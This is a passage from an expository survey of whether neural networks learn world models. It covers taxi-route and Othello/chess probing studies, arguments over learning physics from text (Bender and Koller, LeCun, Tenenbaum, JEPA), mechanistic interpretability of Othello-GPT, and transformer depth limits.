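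### Taxi rides in Manhattan

To apply the measures to something less artificial, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a single stretch between neighbouring intersections. Each route consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N, E, E", and a marker for the end. The networks see no map and no coordinates. If a network learned the streets from such lists, it would in effect have mapped the city from taxi directions alone. The researchers trained networks from random weights on three kinds of route:

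- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the start and end of a real taxi ride from 2014.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, each the shortest way after the researchers added random delays to the streets, as traffic might.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that take a random legal turn at every intersection and end wherever they happen to end.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. They produced legal routes between new pairs of origins and destinations 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the activations. Results on the new measures were different, as the table shows. A perfect map would score 100% on all of them.

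| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |

The random-walk network almost always separated different states, but in half the cases it treated two routes to the same state differently. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared continuations only one turn long, so the fault appears only in longer continuations, as in Connect-4.

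The choice of threshold matters a good deal. In a smaller run, lowering it from 10% to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression score from 16% to 79%, and its distinction scores at the lower threshold were still 100% and 97%. That result is fairly close to perfect, though no threshold gives a perfect one, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that none makes the network's map coherent. The two networks trained on shortest paths had distinction scores below 50% at every threshold.

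Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They fixed the intersections in their real places, had the network generate 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points, and added the streets those routes needed. The procedure used a real street whenever one fit. It invented a street only when the network made an illegal turn, and chose the one that let the route continue legally for as long as possible. Even so, the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends.

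A few random errors in the routes might spoil any map drawn from them, so the researchers took correct routes and relabelled random turns, at a rate that made as many routes illegal as the network had. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes did, so the network's errors weren't just randomly mislabelled turns.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks could recover from detours, as a driver with a good map can. They sometimes replaced the turn a network had chosen with another legal one. The replacement was either random or adversarial, meaning the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. A legal way to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn.

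| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

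In the 1% column, about a third of the routes failed. The shortest-path routes average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of interference at each turn should affect roughly the same share. A single wrong turn therefore seems usually to have been enough to make the network fail, even though it found the best route almost every time without interference. The shortcut view predicts this pattern, in which performance is excellent under familiar conditions but collapses after a change that someone with a map could easily handle.

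The same study includes a smaller test of eight ordinary language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on puzzles about how three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. Its compression score was only 21%, compared with 53% for the best model.

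This is weaker evidence than the taxi results because low scores could come from ordinary reasoning errors as well as from a missing world model. A model fails on a pair if its answers differ on any of five statements, so a model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only about 37% of pairs.

### What varied training data changes

Othello-GPT shows the same contrast between kinds of training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions trained by Li and colleagues, one on random legal games and one on championship games. The random-game version scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both precision and recall for distinction, so by these measures it had recovered the rules almost completely. The championship version scored 0% on compression, with 65% precision and 27% recall on distinction. Both versions played only legal games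 when the researchers didn't interfere. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship version finished 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the random-game version.

Random games teach a network more than expert games because they lead to every sort of position, and the network can predict them well only by learning exactly which moves are legal. Expert games cover far fewer positions and reward the network for predicting good moves. Similarly, the shortest-path data contains no taxi that goes round the block or has to turn back, so the network gets no practice at continuing from such places, and training doesn't penalize a rule that works only along sensible routes.

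The distinction scores therefore also underrate networks trained on purposeful data. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a street that leads away from the destination, and the measure would then treat that street as missing from the predictor's map. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, note the same problem in chess, where a network trained on strong games has no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A network can therefore have low recall and still have a good map. The detours are better evidence because they only require the network to find some legal way to continue.

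The varied datasets were also larger, which further complicates the comparison. In Othello, Li and colleagues had far fewer championship games than random ones. In Manhattan, the amount of training can't fully explain the difference. The network trained on noisy shortest paths did far worse than the random-walk network, even though the two were the same size and it processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, by going through its data five times.

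Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks on 500,000 to 10 million random games, or on 500,000 to 16 million games played by people or chess programs. Each network then played Black against opponents that made only legal moves, and lost if it replied with an illegal one. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

None of the networks proved reliable. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, and the one trained on 10 million did so in 67%. For networks trained on purposeful games, the figures were 82% with 500,000 games and 11% with 16 million. More data helped in both cases, but random games gave no advantage over the same number of purposeful ones.

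Much of the second group's success came from facing familiar positions, since a network that predicts strong replies tends to steer the game towards positions like those in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by starting games from positions reached by random moves. After 60 such moves, the random opponent's success rate against the network trained on 16 million human games rose from 11% to 50%. A stronger opponent, which chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply, rose from just under 40% to 86%. That is still below the 97% it achieved against the network trained on 10 million random games, although the games against that network began from more familiar positions. So variety in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network learns the rules. But purposeful data makes it easy to overestimate what a network has learned, because ordinary tests seldom reach unfamiliar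 positions.

### Whether a flawed map is still a map

One reply to Vafa and colleagues is that a tourist map with a few wrong streets still represents the city, and it would be unreasonable to say that its owner is navigating by rules of thumb. Craik made a similar point when he said that every working model breaks down somewhere.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) go further and argue that the random-walk network's map is accurate. They examined the activations of the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained. For 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly identify the taxi's position on at least 90% of visits. At intersections not used to fit their probes, they could also read where each legal turn would lead in 89% of cases.

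To check that the network uses this information, they let a taxi drive to an intersection one turn from its destination. They then edited the activations to encode a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit encoded a random intersection.

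The network also encodes the direction of the destination, separately from its position. When Beckmann and colleagues deleted this "compass", more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the network's success rate in reaching distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

If the map is so accurate, something else must explain the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues find that the network often loses track of the taxi's position. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections in a space with only a few hundred dimensions, so their encodings overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then favours a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This happens mostly when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of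 the situations in ordinary training routes and 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns.

An accurate map could produce such a strange drawing if the network confused two intersections. The reconstruction treats each illegal turn as a street leaving the taxi's true position, when the turn would actually belong to a real street somewhere else. The comparison with randomly relabelled turns doesn't rule this out, because errors caused by confusing intersections wouldn't be random either.

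Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In another experiment, the compression score fell from 98% to 17% when they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away. The measure therefore depends partly on how hard the rest of the drive is, as well as on whether the network represents the two routes as leading to the same place.

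The results of repairing the network only partly support this account. Adding the correct position to the activations after every move raised the share of legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under heavy adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, and compression from 52% to 69%. If losing track of position were the network's only problem, and the repair fully fixed it, success under detours should have risen more.

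Some of the remaining errors may come from short training. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk network on only one pass through its data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that a smaller network, trained on six passes through the same routes, scored 85% with random detours at three-quarters of turns, compared with 74% for the original. Adding a training objective that rewards the network for predicting its own next activations raised the score to 95%, and the reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors.

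Other changes to training can improve the scores for the wrong reason. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict several tokens ahead. This training pushes a network to encode histories alike if they share a future. In a toy example with two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Merging histories helps compression, but it can also introduce streets that don't exist.

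The reply is largely right about the random-walk network, and Vafa and colleagues' description of it as "very far from recovering the true street map" is too harsh. The reply doesn't hold for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Both networks do represent compass directions. Combined with rules about which turns usually follow which, that would be enough to produce sensible routes but wouldn't help much after a detour.

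The probe's 91% accuracy on the shortest-path network is weak evidence against this, because a probe can detect information that has little effect on the network's output. Beckmann and colleagues fitted their own probe, which identified the current intersection 92% of the time. When they used that probe's directions in activation space to edit the taxi's position, the network made the matching turn in only about 20% of cases. This suggests that most of what the probe could read had little effect on the route.

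In chess, too, a network can make illegal moves even when a probe can read the correct board from its activations. When an opponent in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments provoked an illegal move from the network trained on 16 million human games, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read. They conclude that in most of their networks the board has no causal effect on the predictions. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer, by which point a network may have finished using the board. When Karvonen edited the board represented in his chess network's activations, its moves changed in the expected way.

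All three taxi networks chose legal turns almost perfectly, but only the one trained on random walks had learned a map of the streets. The other two had learned little more than a sense of direction. Both kinds can end up on the wrong street, but the difference matters for improving them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the training data made more difference than the size of the network or the training objective, and they suggest that the random-walk network might mainly need practice on long drives to distant places. Networks trained only on the best routes would first have to learn the streets.

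## The case that text alone cannot teach physical simulation

Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks had an advantage over a chatbot because their training routes ran through the streets the networks had to learn. Ordinary text may leave out the physical facts a chatbot would need, because people write for readers who already know what a room looks like and how things fall. Some researchers conclude that no amount of text will teach a system to simulate the physical world.

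Skeptics give several reasons, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a mug stands partly over the edge of a table, and someone bumps the table. A text-only model might fail to predict what happens because text lacks the information, since hardly anyone writes down how far a mug can stick out before it tips. Or text might contain enough information, spread over thousands of stories about spills and a few physics textbooks, but next-token prediction might not extract it because simpler patterns predict the words almost as well. Or the model might have learned the relevant physics and still fail because words are the wrong format for tracking a tipping mug from moment to moment.

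These problems have different remedies. If text lacks the information, a model needs other data, such as video or touch. If text contains the information but prediction fails to extract it, a better training method might succeed with the same text. If words are the wrong format, the model could pass the physics question to a program that calculates in numbers.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

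The best-known argument that text lacks something essential is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which distinguishes the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding is working out *i* from *e*. The intent concerns something outside language, such as the window a speaker has in mind when saying "Open the window!" A model trained only to predict text is given expressions without intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to intents.

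In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

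The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what A means and cannot help.

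Bender and Koller gave a version of this last question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. They are trained on far more text than the octopus saw. Their developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, so they no longer learn from text prediction alone. The argument is about what a system can learn from form in principle, so better answers don't refute it, but they make it harder to say which practical test a text-trained system is bound to fail.

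The argument is also about whether a system knows which objects its words name, not whether it can simulate them. A system can have a world model without that knowledge. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but it might still learn how the things on the islands relate to one another, for example that coconuts are heavy and that a frayed rope snaps. Craik counted the tide predictor as a model although it has no connection to the sea, and Othello-GPT tracked the discs although nothing tied its tokens to a physical board.

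Bender and Koller make a similar argument about computer programs. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the code alone doesn't supply that. But real code often includes tests that specify a function's output for a given input. So a corpus that seems to contain only form can include a good deal of evidence about meaning, and the same may be true of stories about mugs.

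### What people leave out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a broader case against learning from text alone. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs, whose founding belief is that "real intelligence does not start in language". In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that much of what people and animals know is neither verbal nor symbolic. The Decoder reports that they expect language models to fall far short of people no matter how long the models are trained.

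The roboticist Martin Hebert, in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), says that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. Most people can pick up a mug but could not say how hard they grip it, so this knowledge seldom gets into text.

LeCun also argues in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that a four-year-old has taken in as much data by sight as the biggest language model has by reading, and that blind children learn through touch instead. However, this comparison counts raw data, and one moment of sight is nearly identical to the next. LeCun himself wants models to discard the visual details they can't predict. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information sight provides.

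World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argues that text and spatial data contain different kinds of patterns. Language models learn the statistical structure of text, while the company wants models to learn the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. When a camera moves two steps to the left, nearly every pixel changes in a way largely determined by geometry, but the sentence "I moved two steps to the left" leaves out almost all of this information.

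This is a good reason to expect models to learn geometry inefficiently from text. Text can still contain information about geometry, because what people write about a garden depends partly on how the garden is laid out.

### Traces of perception

The best reply to the claim that text lacks the necessary information is that text records some of what writers saw and did. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so next-token prediction can train a model on several kinds of physical question. A model has to predict the result of an action to continue "She let go of the mug, and it", and infer an action from its result to continue "The mug lay in pieces, so she must have". Zhu suggests that such training may produce implicit representations of the world, though this leaves open how accurate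 they are.

Colour allows a fairly clean test, because people can't learn it by touch and a text-only model can't see it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, compared the representations of colour words in text-only models of the time, such as BERT, with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB. In this coordinate system, the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. If text preserves this arrangement, the representation of "orange" should lie closer to "red" than to "blue".

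The arrangement of colours derived from text matched their arrangement in perception significantly better than chance. Warm colours matched better on average than cool ones, and the differences seemed to depend partly on how people use the words, including how often they appear in set phrases. Text therefore preserves some of the structure of colour perception. But this structure is a fixed arrangement, and a simulation also needs rules for how things change.

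In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could learn direction words. They gave each model small grids written as text, with a few examples of what a word such as "left" meant in them, and then asked about related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could also use some words not covered by its examples.

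A model might do this by recalling similar grids from its training data, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions, which changed what each word referred to but kept the relations between the words. The largest model did better with rotated directions than with randomly reassigned words. This suggests that it had learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a particular grid. If the same is true of the octopus, it might learn a great deal from a short visit to the islands.

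Both studies used models that are now very weak, so they show only the minimum that text can teach. Repeating them on today's strongest models would not establish how much more text alone can teach, because many of those models have also learned from images. The studies are enough to reject the claim that text contains no perceptual information, but it is much less clear whether text contains enough to simulate a falling mug.

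### What prediction can extract

LeCun worked for at least ten years on teaching systems about the physical world by having them predict video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He says this is because a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. A frame also contains many details that the earlier frames don't determine. So his objection to predicting every detail applies mainly to pixels, and he accepts that it causes little trouble with words.

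His objection to language models has more to do with action. He uses "world model" to mean the transition function *T* from earlier, applied to actions that an agent only imagines taking. An agent with a world model can set itself a goal and search for actions that would achieve it, even in a situation it has never encountered. A pure language model produces one token after another without such a search. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, developers therefore have to train it for every kind of question it may face, and it can suddenly look "totally stupid" on one they missed.

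This is close to the view that models rely on shortcuts, and the taxi networks trained on shortest paths give it some support. But the network trained on random walks learned an accurate map by the same method. Models trained on prediction can evidently learn the structure behind a sequence when doing so improves their predictions. It is still unclear how often this is the case with ordinary text.

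The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum helped develop the account of intuitive physics as a noisy physics engine. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that the ability to model a changing world doesn't simply emerge from learning to predict images, speech or other sensory data, so giving a language model cameras would not meet his objection. He thinks brains have this ability from the start. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, but it can move objects around to get what it wants.

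The mouse shows that an animal can do a lot with little experience if its brain starts with the right structure. It is weaker evidence about systems that start with almost no structure but learn from a huge amount of data. The mouse's brain evolved over a very long time, and training may be able to do some of what evolution did.

### Words as a format for simulation

A model that has learned the right physics still needs a way to apply it. LeCun thinks the search for a solution should happen in "an abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language. For example, a mug's angle changes smoothly as it tips, and "it tilts a little further" leaves out the exact amount, which determines whether the mug falls.

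However, language models calculate with continuous activations rather than words. The objection is more convincing for reasoning tokens, because a model that writes out each step has to fit the state into text. Even then, it can write coordinates, and some puzzles about mental images have purely verbal solutions.

Tenenbaum's group avoids the problem by using the language model only as a translator. In one experiment, Cedegao Zhang, Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand and Tenenbaum described tables with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. If several tall red stacks stand near the centre and a few short stacks, less than half yellow, stand at the edge, most people would probably answer red. If only one of the tall stacks is red, yellow becomes more likely.

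The language model turned each description into code for a simulation, which the researchers ran. They averaged the results over a few translations and a few runs of each. Tenenbaum reports that these averages predicted people's judgments almost as well as a similar model had in an earlier study with pictures. He contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which models trained on images and text did poorly at matching people's judgments about whether a stack of blocks was stable.

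The experiment supports the claim that words are a poor format for simulation, since a small language model did well once something else did the physics. It also shows that a short verbal description can hold enough information to simulate a particular scene. But it can't show that text teaches physics, because people wrote at least part of the modelling code in each area Tenenbaum's group has studied, as he acknowledges. A language model that wrote the whole simulator would be a much harder case for his side. It would have learned its physics from text, and the weakness of words as a format for simulation would no longer matter much.

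### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs divides its alternative into three kinds of world model according to what they output. A renderer produces images, such as a view of a mug from a new angle. A simulator produces the state of the world, such as where the mug goes when someone pushes it. A planner produces actions, such as the hand movements needed to pick it up. Renderers are the most commercially mature, but the company warns that their output is meant to look plausible and can't be relied on to design a building. It considers simulators the most important, partly because robots can train in them.

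World Labs' recent model is largely generative. *Atlas* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, which places each image at a position in space and generates what comes next. It can produce up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. World Labs therefore objects to training on text alone, but not to generating images, which LeCun considers the wrong target. Researchers also disagree about how much physics such video models learn.

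LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns an image *o*ₜ into a list of numbers, *z*ₜ = *E*(*o*ₜ). A predictor *F* takes this list and an action *a*ₜ and predicts the next list. In simplified form, training reduces the error

‖*F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖².

The system never has to reproduce the image, so the encoder can leave out details that don't help with prediction. But the encoder could also turn every image into the same list, which would make the error zero. To prevent this, training includes a second term that keeps the lists spread out. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as *g*, simulates different sequences of actions, and picks the one whose final predicted state is closest to *g*.

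As a simulation gets longer, small errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AMI Labs and several universities, including LeCun, addresses both problems by stacking several JEPAs. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level makes a rough plan to reach the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. This repeats down the stack until the bottom level chooses the actual movements.

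In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze using images. It succeeded 18% of the time with a one-level model, 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The upper levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, much as a person planning a walk ignores individual steps. A three-level version that used the same representation throughout succeeded only a little over half as often as the full system. When the researchers kept the full system's upper representations but used them only to measure the distance to the goal, success was at most 22%.

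The 18% baseline is another JEPA trained on images and actions. The result shows that planning on several time scales helps this kind of system, but it is not direct evidence about what a model can learn from text, because no language model was tested on the maze.

Zhang and colleagues also found that predicting in an abstract space doesn't guarantee a useful abstraction. In videos of real robot arms, the background changes between recordings but is easy to predict within each one, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm. The resulting plans scored zero. They fixed this by also training the system to infer the action between two successive states. A version of the objection to next-token prediction therefore applies to LeCun's method, which can also reduce its error without learning what matters.

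The improved system produced better plans for these videos, but the researchers scored the plans against recorded movements and have not yet tested the system controlling a physical robot. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports a further problem, that in stacked planners the lower level often can't reach the states the upper level proposes. Its solution is to have the upper level predict where the lower level will end up. The resulting system succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot tasks, and further practice improved its performance on a real robot.

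## What board-game models compute inside

LeCun and Tenenbaum doubt that learning to predict sequences is enough to produce a good simulator. Board-game networks trained this way are small enough for researchers to trace what that training produced, sometimes one unit at a time. The Othello experiments of Li and colleagues left open whether the network computes the board state with one general procedure or with many narrow rules, often called a "bag of heuristics".

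### One rule in one unit

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a single rule through the network. Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers has two parts. The first, called attention, copies information from earlier moves in the list to the current one. The second, a set of 2,048 units called neurons, combines the information now held at the current move.

The study starts from a game in which a player has just moved to A4. It is now the opponent's turn, so the new disc and any discs it trapped count as "yours". After the first layer, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After the second layer, it correctly reads "yours". The largest contribution to this shift, about 37%, came from unit 421 of the second layer, which follows this rule:

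- If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The three squares lie in a line from A4, so a move at A4 often traps the discs on them. But the unit checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, which is much less than the rules of Othello require.

The study then looked at 50 games that included a move to A4. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty at that point and the unit stayed inactive, consistent with the rule. The unit activated in the other 44, and the rule was right about both squares in 37 of those (84%). In the remaining seven, the move had trapped discs in a different direction, and at least one of the two squares was "mine". The probe still read the correct owner by the fifth layer in all seven, so other parts of the network must have corrected the unit's mistake.

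The study also explains how unit 421 detects that B4 is empty. A unit in the first layer activates and suppresses unit 421 when A4 appears in the list of moves before B4 does. If B4 came earlier, attention carries a strong signal from B4's position in the list, which keeps the first-layer unit inactive.

The study conjectures that the network builds its representation of the board from many such rules, each of which slightly shifts how a few squares are represented. The evidence is one well-documented example from 50 games, and it comes from measuring how much each unit contributes to the probe's reading, not from disabling units to see what changes.

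### Finding rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for such rules in every unit. For each one, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict how active the unit would be. The questions could be about the content of any square, the last move, or which discs that move had flipped, with at most four questions on each path through the tree. A path that ends in high activity can be read as a rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine", which describes one way a move to C1 can be legal.

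The trees worked best in the sixth and seventh layers. In the sixth, they explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units (45%). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such units with the outputs of their trees, but performance fell sharply when they removed the units instead. The trees therefore capture much of what these units contribute.

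The researchers also ran a more precise test of whether a unit does the job its tree describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns of discs that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the units whose rules matched the first pattern, then compared the effect on positions with only the first pattern and positions with only the second. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area.

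| Effect on the legal move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The units matter most for the pattern in their rules. But in about two-thirds of the matching cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something else in the network also supports it. The effect was weaker for the squares next to the centre.

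A network that understood Othello perfectly might also have rules in its sixth and seventh layers. By then it has mostly worked out the board, and whether a move is legal depends on single lines of squares. If *d* squares lie beyond an empty square in some direction, a move there can trap from 1 to *d* − 1 discs in that direction. Counting each possible run length as one pattern, there are 960 patterns across all eight directions and all 60 playable squares. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a network could check for all 960 and never make a mistake. One layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice that many units.

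A pattern with *k* trapped discs has *k* + 2 conditions, because the target square must be empty and the line must end in the player's own disc. Four questions are therefore enough only for runs of one or two discs. The trees failed to describe many units, and some of these may follow longer rules.

### From one board to the next

Computing the board from the moves is harder than finding legal moves on it. A network of the standard design, called a *transformer*, can't update a finished board move by move through a whole game, because each update needs another layer. At any layer, the computation for move 20 can use only what the previous layers have worked out for earlier moves. If the board after move 19 is complete at the fifth layer, the sixth layer can use it to compute the board after move 20, the seventh can do the same for move 21, and the eighth, which is the last, for move 22. The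 network therefore has to build each board largely from unfinished versions of earlier ones.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show part of this process in a smaller, six-layer Othello network. Their method, dictionary learning, approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is an entry in a large learned dictionary and most weights *w* are zero. Many entries stand for a single recognizable fact, such as "the current move is G3" or "B3 is a legal move". Unlike probing, the method doesn't require researchers to specify the facts in advance, and it found every type of fact that earlier probes had.

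He et al. then traced which entries in lower layers made a given entry active. In one game, three consecutive moves had just left a black disc trapped between two white ones. Attention in the first layer fetched these moves and marked which player had made each. The units of the second layer then acted as an AND gate. If the two outer discs were White's and the middle one was Black's, they marked the middle one as flipped.

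The third layer combined information about who owned several nearby squares. It copied one disc's label unchanged from two moves earlier, when the same player was moving. It took the labels of three more squares from the previous move and swapped "mine" and "yours", because the turn had passed. Finally, it added the disc that had just flipped. Different parts of the attention layer did the copying and the swapping.

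This looks more systematic than unit 421's rule, since copying and swapping labels is a sensible method for any square. But He and colleagues present it as a case study of chosen inputs and don't say how widely it applies. The three sources they traced supplied only a small part of the total signal, and most of the rest came from entries with similar meanings. Work by Maar in 2025 also suggests a more systematic method. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar found "flip" circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board and are not local rules. Othello-GPT therefore seems to combine special rules with some more general mechanisms.

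### Whether local rules exclude a world model

Local rules in Othello-GPT don't show that it lacks a world model, though such rules are sometimes taken as evidence that a network has none. A programmer would probably write the rules of Othello as a short loop that searches outward from the new disc in each direction, but a computer running that loop still performs a long series of checks on particular squares. A network that handles all squares at once has to make those checks in parallel, with separate weights for separate parts of the board. Even a perfect implementation might therefore look like many unrelated rules from the inside.

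Unit 421 is wrong whenever B4 or C4 is "mine", but this does no harm if later layers always correct the error. In the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the corrections almost always succeed, even when researchers replace some of its moves. The version trained on championship games usually fails when researchers do this, presumably because its rules work for positions that strong players reach but not always for others.

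Each rule in Othello-GPT is a heuristic, but together the rules produce a nearly complete record of the board state. Othello-GPT can therefore rely on heuristics and still have a world model, because none of the definitions used so far requires a world model to be computed elegantly. But it may still fail on unfamiliar positions, as skeptics worry, because thousands of approximate rules may leave gaps that a short general procedure would not.

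Some board-game networks also look ahead to future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, represents the best future moves. They also found that in certain positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. This is closer to mental simulation than anything found in Othello-GPT. However, Leela's network receives the board as input, so the result doesn't show whether a network can work out the board from a list of moves.

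### Why long sequences are hard

Rules and repairs both use up layers, and a network has a fixed number of them. This matters little in Othello, where a game lasts at most 60 moves. For longer sequences, there is a theoretical limit on what a transformer can track without writing out intermediate steps.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups with different objects under them, and the network reads a list of the shuffles. The order matters, because swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. The shuffles can be applied one at a time, but it is faster to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds this way and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers in the network stays the same.

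A cleverer method might avoid this growth, and the theoretical argument is meant to rule that out:

1. With some simplifying assumptions about attention and numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what *constant-depth threshold circuits* can. These circuits have a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on, which makes the circuits good at counting. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰.
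2. Tracking five shuffled cups is as hard as any problem in a larger class, NC¹, which allows the number of stages to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.
3. Complexity theorists generally assume that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through shuffles of every length, because it would then be able to solve all of those problems too.

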